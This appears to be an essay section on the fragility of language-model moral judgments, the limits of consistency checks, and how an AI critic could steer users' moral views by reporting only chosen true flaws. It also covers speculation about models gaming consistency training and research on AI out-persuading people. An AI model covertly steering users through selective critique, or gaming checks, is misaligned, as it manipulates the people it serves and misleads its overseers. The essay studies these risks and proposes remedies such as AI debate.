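van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did measure random variation, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 read each post and blamed the writer, the other person, both or neither, or gave no verdict. The researchers then altered the posts, or the way they asked for a verdict, and counted how often the verdict changed.

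| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; they asked again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the reader, such as what friends thought | 10.8% |
| The narration, retold in the first or third person without the forum's jargon | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
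| The instructions, removed so that the model simply responded to the story | 55.0% |

Changing a trivial detail therefore made no more difference than asking again. Retelling the story made a large difference, changing 21.3 per cent of verdicts when the retelling was in the first person and 27.3 per cent when it was in the third. The point of view may not be the reason, because the original posts were already in the first person and the first-person retellings mainly removed the forum's way of talking.

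The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others. They come from 100 posts that the researchers chose so that each way of assigning blame was equally common. This gave extra weight to posts where a model had blamed both people or neither, and those verdicts were the least stable. In the last row, another model also inferred a verdict from free-form advice, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

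In one post, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. The new verdict could be a mistake, since what he did to his girlfriend hadn't changed. But a man who sees nothing to question in his behaviour may be more at fault than one who has doubts, and the researchers say such changes could be reasonable.

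The researchers are more confident that retelling a story preserves what matters. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and judged that every one kept the core conflict. But the researchers concede that a retelling can subtly change who seems to be acting, how clear their intentions are and how close the people seem. If the retellings were morally equivalent to the originals, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong whenever the verdict changed, so at least 12 per cent of the verdicts across all the pairs were wrong.

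Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers varied how they asked the questions.

### Defending a verdict

A model may change its verdict when someone rewords the question and still defend each verdict well. Henselmans and colleagues tested such defences on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A judge model identified the type of argument the tested model had given for its verdict, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. The judge then adapted the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma, and the tested model answered them. Two judge models scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

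The nine models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. They contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1 per cent of the scored defences. When they had trouble with a question, they usually qualified the claim, for example by adding that it might not hold in every situation.

A qualification may be an honest response to a good objection or a way of avoiding one. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring cannot separate the two, because that would require judging whether the original claim needed narrowing. The same difficulty arises when someone protects a moral principle by adding exceptions.

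Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each served as both judge and contestant, which could have biased the scores. There is little sign that Claude favoured itself. It failed at least one criterion in 54.8 per cent of its scored defences, the highest rate of the nine contestants, and GPT-5.4 judged Claude's main weakness about as harshly as Claude did.

These results are compatible with the instability that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found. In the defence study, the model had the argument in its context and could keep defending it, whereas the rewording study presented each version separately. The argument a model presents may also differ from the one that led to its verdict, so a critic who tests only the presented argument may be testing the wrong one. For every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the final justification used a different type of argument from the preceding reasoning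 on at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

### What a failure or a pass shows

If a system fails a sound consistency check, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo would have denied a suspect bail but granted it after a further crime. The suspect may have deserved bail in both cases or in neither.

Passing a consistency check shows much less than failing one. If the checks require only that equivalent cases get the same verdict, a system that passes them all would still pass with every verdict reversed. The bail check would catch that reversal, but a system that grants bail to everyone would pass it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes in a footnote that consistency checks fail when a model has a consistent false belief.

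Two equally accurate systems can get different results on consistency checks. Suppose each misjudges one case in five, and there are only two possible verdicts. The first makes its mistakes at random, so it judges a pair of equivalent cases differently 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time and fails the checks. The second always misjudges the same kinds of case, so it never judges such a pair differently and passes.

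Whether a system passes also depends on which cases the testers try. Fluri and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's decision, but paraphrasing the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation. Similarly, *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models answered consistently within each of two moral questionnaires, but their answers about abstract values conflicted with their judgments about concrete violations.

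Whether consistent systems are more accurate on average seems to depend on the task and the test. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared models' forecasts with what later happened. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a certain property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. In medicine, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. This may be because a model can do well on such a test by keeping its first answer, right or wrong. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule.

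Researchers cannot easily find out which of these patterns holds in ethics, because they have no record of correct moral verdicts to check against. Forecasters, by contrast, eventually learn what happened, and physicians can often recognize a clinical mistake.

### Training a system to pass

Developers might respond to failures by trying to make a system more consistent. Fluri and colleagues did this by instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together, so that the chances of an event happening and not happening would add up to 100 per cent. The rate of serious failures on that check fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the rate on a different check, which asked the same question in different words, rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

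Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but that making a forecaster more consistent did not improve its accuracy. They built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts until the answers to related questions fit together. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program was built to satisfy, but not on other checks.

Neither experiment retrained a model or concerned ethics, but similar problems could arise if developers rewarded a system for passing moral consistency checks. If its verdicts on two equivalent cases differ, it can pass by correcting the wrong verdict or by changing the right one to match, and it earns the same reward either way. It could also learn to answer every dilemma with "it depends", which rarely contradicts anything.

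Training would also build in the testers' opinions about which cases are alike. If developers treated the two library questions as equivalent and rewarded the system for answering them the same way, it would learn to ignore how many people benefit from the libraries, which matters a great deal to a utilitarian.

Developers could reduce these risks by using some kinds of consistency check only for testing, never for training. That would show whether the system had become more consistent in general or had only learned to pass the checks used in training. They would also have to judge whether the verdicts that changed during training had changed for the better, because no consistency check can determine that.

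## How a critic can steer moral views by choosing which flaws to report

A critic can report only real flaws in someone's moral views and still control which views they end up with. Suppose Nora holds these four:

1. Lying is always wrong.
2. You may lie to a murderer who is looking for his victim.
3. You may always do whatever has the best outcome.
4. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five.

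Views 1 and 2 contradict each other. So do views 3 and 4, provided that killing the patient would have the best outcome. Suppose too that whenever a principle clashes with Nora's verdict on a case, she keeps the verdict. A critic who has found both clashes can then choose among four results:

| Clashes the critic reports | What Nora gives up | Principles she still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | The ban on lying and the outcome principle |
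| Only the one about lying | The ban on lying | The outcome principle |
| Only the one about the surgeon | The outcome principle | The ban on lying |
| Both | Both principles | Neither |

The choice matters when Nora meets a new case. She raises money for famine relief and could get a large donation by falsely telling a rich man that his business rival has already given. She is sure the lie would save many lives and that any harm it did would not outweigh this. If she has heard only about the clash over lying, she will conclude that she may tell the lie, because it has the best outcome. If she has heard only about the surgeon, she will conclude that she may not, because lying is always wrong. Either way, the critic told her something true that she could check in a minute. If she has heard about both clashes, she can't settle the question with either principle and has to think about the donation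 itself.

*Selective critique* means reporting real flaws in some views while omitting the flaws of others. It can be unintentional. A critic may have looked harder at one view, and an AI system may have been trained on far more objections to a famous theory than to an obscure one.

A critic that knows of *k* flaws can include or omit each one, so it has 2^k possible true reports, counting silence. Ten flaws allow 1,024 reports. Many of these would lead the person to the same view, but a critic that wants a particular result needs only one report that produces it.

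### What the critic chooses

The critic's influence begins with the choice of which view to examine. Someone who asks only for objections to utilitarianism may drift towards a rival theory merely because nobody has attacked it. Suppose Nora thinks that two rival theories are equally likely to be true, that each has five serious flaws, and that each flaw she hears about halves the odds of the theory it counts against. Hearing about all ten flaws would leave her confidence in each theory at 50 per cent, but hearing only the five against one theory would lower her confidence in it to about 3 per cent.

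The critic also chooses which of a view's flaws to report, and a real flaw may hardly matter. One critique that Cooper and colleagues collected is about approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Defenders say this system spares voters from thinking tactically. The critique describes a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think tactically. Four raters scored the critique's correctness at 0.96 or higher, but none gave it more than 0.35 overall. A critic who wanted to protect approval voting could look even-handed by reporting this flaw and leaving out worse ones.

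The order in which the critic reports flaws can also matter. Nora's two principles conflict if a lie ever has the best outcome, since one forbids the lie and the other permits it. Suppose she trusts the outcome principle more than the ban on lying. If the critic reports this conflict first, she drops the ban. When she then hears about the surgeon, she drops the outcome principle too and has no principle left. But if she hears about the surgeon first, she drops only the outcome principle, and she keeps the ban on lying because the conflict no longer affects her when the critic reports it. In the first case, a careful person would ask whether to restore the ban, because she has since rejected her only reason for dropping it, but people may not remember why they gave something up. A critic who knows of ten flaws can choose which to report, and in what order, in nearly ten million ways.

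Finally, the critic can suggest which of two conflicting claims is the weak one. "You would lie to the murderer, so your ban on lying must be wrong" and "You think lying is always wrong, so you can't really approve of lying to the murderer" describe the same inconsistency. Kant notoriously resolved it the second way, by keeping the ban. A critic could say only that the two views conflict, but it would still have to mention one of them first, and the order could hint at which is weaker.

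### The honest salesman

Economists have studied a similar problem in selling, where a salesman may not lie but can keep quiet about his product's defects. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about the product, can prove any of them, and earns more the more the buyer buys. Milgrom proved that this salesman will disclose everything relevant, because a sensible buyer takes silence as bad news.

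For example, suppose a critic who favours the outcome principle has found between zero and four flaws in it and can prove how many. Nora thinks each number is equally likely.

1. If the critic always kept quiet, Nora would expect two flaws on average. A critic who had found none or one would therefore do better to prove it.
2. Silence then suggests two, three or four flaws, which is three on average. A critic who had found two would now prefer to say so.
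3. Silence then suggests three or four, so a critic who had found three would speak up.
4. Only a critic who had found four has nothing to gain by speaking, so silence tells Nora that there are four.

Nora doesn't have to search for flaws herself. She only has to assume the worst about anything the critic leaves out.

Milgrom stated that this requires a buyer who can verify both facts about the product and statements such as "I have reported everything I know". The buyer must also be able to take in everything reported. For a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, if a theory has twenty flaws and a reader will read about only three, a critic would show the three most damaging. The reader should then assume that the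 other seventeen are no more serious than the mildest of the three. That inference isn't always safe, because in the model described in *Selected Facts* a speaker does not always reveal the strongest fact in her favour, so the listener has to allow that she may be understating her case.

How much a fact proves depends on who chose to report it and why. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes an election with ten voters. Someone who knows how all ten will vote mentions three who support candidate A. If he is a friend making conversation, you will probably take the three as typical and expect A to win. But if he is trying to convince you that A will win, you will suspect that he picked those three because they support A.

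Glazer and Rubinstein also work out what a listener should do when there is time for only a few facts. Suppose Nora should reject a theory if it fails at least three of five tests, it is equally likely to pass or fail each one, and a hostile critic has time to show her only two failures. If any two failures persuade her, she will be wrong in ten of the 32 possible combinations of passes and failures, those where the theory fails exactly two tests. She does better to divide the tests into a group of three and a group of two, and to reject the theory only if the critic shows her two failures from the same group. A theory that fails three tests must fail two in one of the groups, so she never keeps a theory she should have rejected. She wrongly rejects one in only four of the 32 combinations, and they prove that no rule does better.

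Another of their examples supports asking a selective speaker for stronger evidence. A speaker has done two tasks and claims that her average rank was in the top half, but she can show only one result. A listener who accepts any result in the top half will be wrong a quarter of the time, but only a sixth of the time if he requires a result in the top third.

### Why silence about a moral view says less

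Readers can rarely infer much from what a moral critic doesn't mention, because nobody has a complete list of a moral theory's flaws to check for omissions. A car buyer, by contrast, may know that a car has a mileage, an accident record and a service history, and can ask about any that the salesman leaves out.

The critic may also be silent because it never looked for flaws. Milgrom mentions the case where a buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has, but does not analyse it. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the outcome principle has a serious flaw. The critic favours the principle, would find the flaw if it looked, and would announce a clean result. If Nora knows that the critic looked, she can infer from its silence that there is a flaw. If she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it looked, its silence should raise her confidence in a flaw from 50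 to about 56 per cent. Even that small rise depends on the critic being able to prove a clean result, which nobody can do for most moral principles because it would mean ruling out every possible counterexample.

A sceptical listener also needs to know what the speaker wants. If Nora doesn't know which moral theory the critic favours, she can't tell which theory's flaws the critic would want to hide. Everyone knows that a salesman wants to sell, but an AI system may lean towards one moral theory without its users, or even its developers, knowing. *Strategic Argumentation*, a paper on biased experts, sets out to analyse listeners who don't know what an expert prefers, and notes that much of the earlier literature ignores them.

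Moral flaws also differ from facts about a car. High mileage counts against a car for every buyer, but the same moral flaw can count against different beliefs for different people. Nora trusts her verdicts, so for her the clash over lying counts against the ban, while for someone like Kant it counted against the verdict. A critic who favoured the ban would therefore hide the clash from Nora and show it to a Kantian.

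People draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out when they know what the speaker could have said. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. The students had favourable reports on Wednesday and Thursday but could use only one. About 69 per cent thought Wednesday was the better reply, although both reports were equally good evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a listener would infer from a reply about Thursday that Wednesday's report favoured the opponent. This is a small classroom survey, and the result depends on everyone knowing the days of the week, whereas a listener who has never heard of Transplant won't notice that a critic has left it out.

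Making flaws easier to check may not solve the problem either. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) analyses a sender who designs one public report for many readers, some of whom will make the effort to verify it. When checking becomes easier, the sender's best report becomes less informative, because a report that moved readers to extreme beliefs would prompt more of them to check. The sender in this model is not choosing among moral flaws, but the result is a reason not to assume that easier checking alone makes people better informed.

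### How far AI systems move people's views

Sebastian Krügel and others published an experiment in 2023 on how ChatGPT's moral advice influences people. As Nokhiz and colleagues summarize it, ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas like the trolley problem, the advice shifted users' judgments, and users underestimated its influence. That version of ChatGPT is now mainly of historical interest, and it gave users a verdict rather than pointing out a flaw in their views.

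Later systems have competed against skilled people. The largest test is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews earlier experiments in which chatbots changed voters' preferences, beliefs in conspiracies and moral views. Its own four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main ones, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them of it, and rated it again.

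Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had more than three times the fundraisers' effect on donations to Save the Children.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far people's views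 moved.

Accuracy seemed to make little difference to persuasion. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people whose partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. If that holds for moral criticism, forbidding a critic to invent flaws might do little to limit its influence. A critic could be very persuasive by reporting twenty real flaws in one theory and none in its rival. But the researchers did not vary accuracy independently of everything else, so this is an extrapolation from a correlation.

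In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on the participants who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A single conversation with an AI system may therefore matter much less than weekly ones.

None of these experiments isolates selective critique. Krügel's participants received advice. Hackenburg's persuaders could argue for a position as well as against its rivals, and could make false claims. The closest evidence is probably the finding by Horne and colleagues that people who read Transplant agreed less with the life-saving principle hours later. This shows that one case can reduce agreement with one principle, but the study did not compare how people with the same views respond when critics report different flaws to them.

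Researchers could run that comparison with people who hold Nora's four views. They would randomly assign each person to hear about the clash over lying, the clash over the surgeon, both or neither, and later ask whether a fundraiser may lie to a donor. If selective critique steers people as the example suggests, those who heard only about the clash over lying should approve of the lie more often than those who heard only about the surgeon. The researchers could also ask each person whether the critic seemed neutral.

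### Making the search even

One remedy is for the critic to search equally hard for flaws in rival views. Suppose two theories have ten flaws each, and each hour of searching has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. A critic who spends nine hours on the first theory and one on the second should expect to find about six flaws in the first and one in the second. Someone who compares those numbers would conclude that the second theory is much better, even though the difference comes only from how long the critic searched each theory.

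Spending equal hours on each theory would correct this, but hours are a poor measure when one theory is easier to attack. Absolute principles are easier to refute than ones that allow exceptions, so a fair search will tend to find more flaws in the theory whose requirements are more precise. Someone also has to decide which rivals to include. A critic could examine Nora's two principles fairly and never mention the possibility that lying always counts against an act but doesn't always make it wrong.

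Critics could also publish a list of everything they examined, including the cases where they found no flaw. Their silence would then be easier to interpret, because Nora could see that a critic had never tested the ban on lying. She could also check a few entries. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who can check only one of two facts. They later explained that it often helps to choose which one at random, because a speaker who is honest about only one of them then risks being caught. Suppose a critic lists 40 cases and has wrongly marked ten of them as raising no problem. If Nora checks five at random and judges them correctly, she has a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten. But checking entries won't reveal awkward cases that the critic left off the list, so other people would have to run their own searches to find them.

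The easiest remedy is for Nora to ask the critic for the strongest objection to the ban on lying before she gives up the outcome principle and adopts the ban. A critic that knows about the murderer and reports only real flaws then has to mention him, refuse to answer, or offer something weaker, like the objection to approval voting. She may not recognize a weak answer as weak, but she could ask a different AI system the same question. The method works only for alternatives she has thought of, and people who have just heard a convincing objection to one view may not realize that they are about to adopt another.

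### Setting critics against each other

People could listen to two critics with opposite aims rather than rely on one to be fair. In *AI debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. One system could defend Nora's ban on lying and the other her outcome principle. Each would have a reason to report the clash that counts against the principle its opponent defends, so Nora would hear about both clashes.

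Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition of this kind brings out all the relevant information. If the listener is sophisticated and knows both the issues and what the speakers want, competition may be unnecessary. If the listener is naive or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general. But when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the listener's need for sophistication and prior knowledge. This last result is hopeful for moral critique, since most people lack both. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute to Milgrom and Roberts a simple condition under which all the relevant information is revealed: whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants the listener to know it.

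Two opposed critics can fail to meet this condition. Neither gains by mentioning a flaw that both theories share, such as ignoring the suffering of animals, or by telling Nora about a third theory that fits all her verdicts. Adding critics helps only if someone wants to defend the view that the others leave out. AI systems trained on similar data may also overlook the same things, however strongly their developers reward them for winning.

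Adding a second critic who can't reply to the first may be worse than having only one. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein return to the problem of five tests in which a listener can hear only two arguments in total. With one speaker, the best possible rule gives the wrong answer in four of the 32 combinations. With two opposed speakers who give one argument each, the best rule is wrong in three if the second speaker can reply to the first, but in the equivalent of five if they speak at the same time.

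They also describe a debate that always gives the correct answer about whether a theory fails at least three tests. The hostile critic names three tests that the theory supposedly fails, and the defender wins by showing that the theory passes one of them. If the theory really fails at least three, the critic can name those and the defender has no answer. If it fails fewer, any list of three must include a test that it passes. The listener has to check only the one claim that the defender disputes, because the threat of being refuted deters the critic from listing tests that the theory passes.

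This model is attractive for AI critics because the judge has to do so little, but it works only if both sides know how the theory did on every test and can prove that it passed when it did. To show that the outcome principle passes the test of the surgeon, its defender would have to prove that the surgeon may kill the patient. Opposed critics can make sure that Nora hears about the case, but they can't settle which verdict is right. They may even make her less sure of the verdict, since the defender's best move is to attack it.

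Listeners also differ in what persuades them. *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate* (Hafer and Landa, 2015) studies debates among such people before a majority vote. It shows that some rules always give speakers an incentive to reveal everything before the voting starts. A key condition is that speakers can restart the debate before every vote. In a conversation with AI critics, the equivalent would be letting either critic speak again whenever Nora is about to change her mind.

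### Critics and advisers

Even if AI critics sometimes steer people, a defender can say that they leave more to a person's own judgment than an adviser does. Like Cephalus, Nora can check a reported clash against her own views and then decide what to do about it. Cooper and colleagues make a related point about philosophy, where few big debates have ended but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

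The critic also has fewer options than an adviser, who could recommend any of the 16 combinations of Nora's four views. As long as she keeps her verdicts, a critic that reports only real clashes can lead her to just four of those combinations, and it can't use a clash to move someone whose views are already consistent. Its plans also depend on her reacting as it expects. She might hear about the surgeon and decide that he may operate after all. An AI system that had talked with her every day for a year could probably predict her reaction better than a stranger, but it could still be wrong.

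These advantages are strongest when Nora already knows which views she is choosing between, but they don't make a critic's influence easier to notice. When an adviser tells her that she may lie to the donor, she knows what it is recommending and can discount it. But when a critic tells her about a surgeon, she has no reason to connect this with her fundraising, and if she later decides not to lie, she will think of that as her own conclusion. Krügel's participants underestimated the influence of advice that told them openly what was right. People may well underestimate a critic's influence even more, though nobody seems to have measured this.

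The comparison also depends on what people would hear otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading. So is much moral argument among friends. A critic that reports flaws selectively but never invents them could still be an improvement on that. But if millions of people consulted the same critic and it left out the same flaws each time, it would have far more influence than any friend.

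Someone who has heard ten of an adviser's verdicts can also guess what it favours and treat its silences with suspicion, as Milgrom's buyer does with the salesman. A critic that never states a view gives people less evidence of its leanings. It could tell Nora which principle it finds more plausible before it reports any flaws, but that would be a moral verdict she can't easily check.
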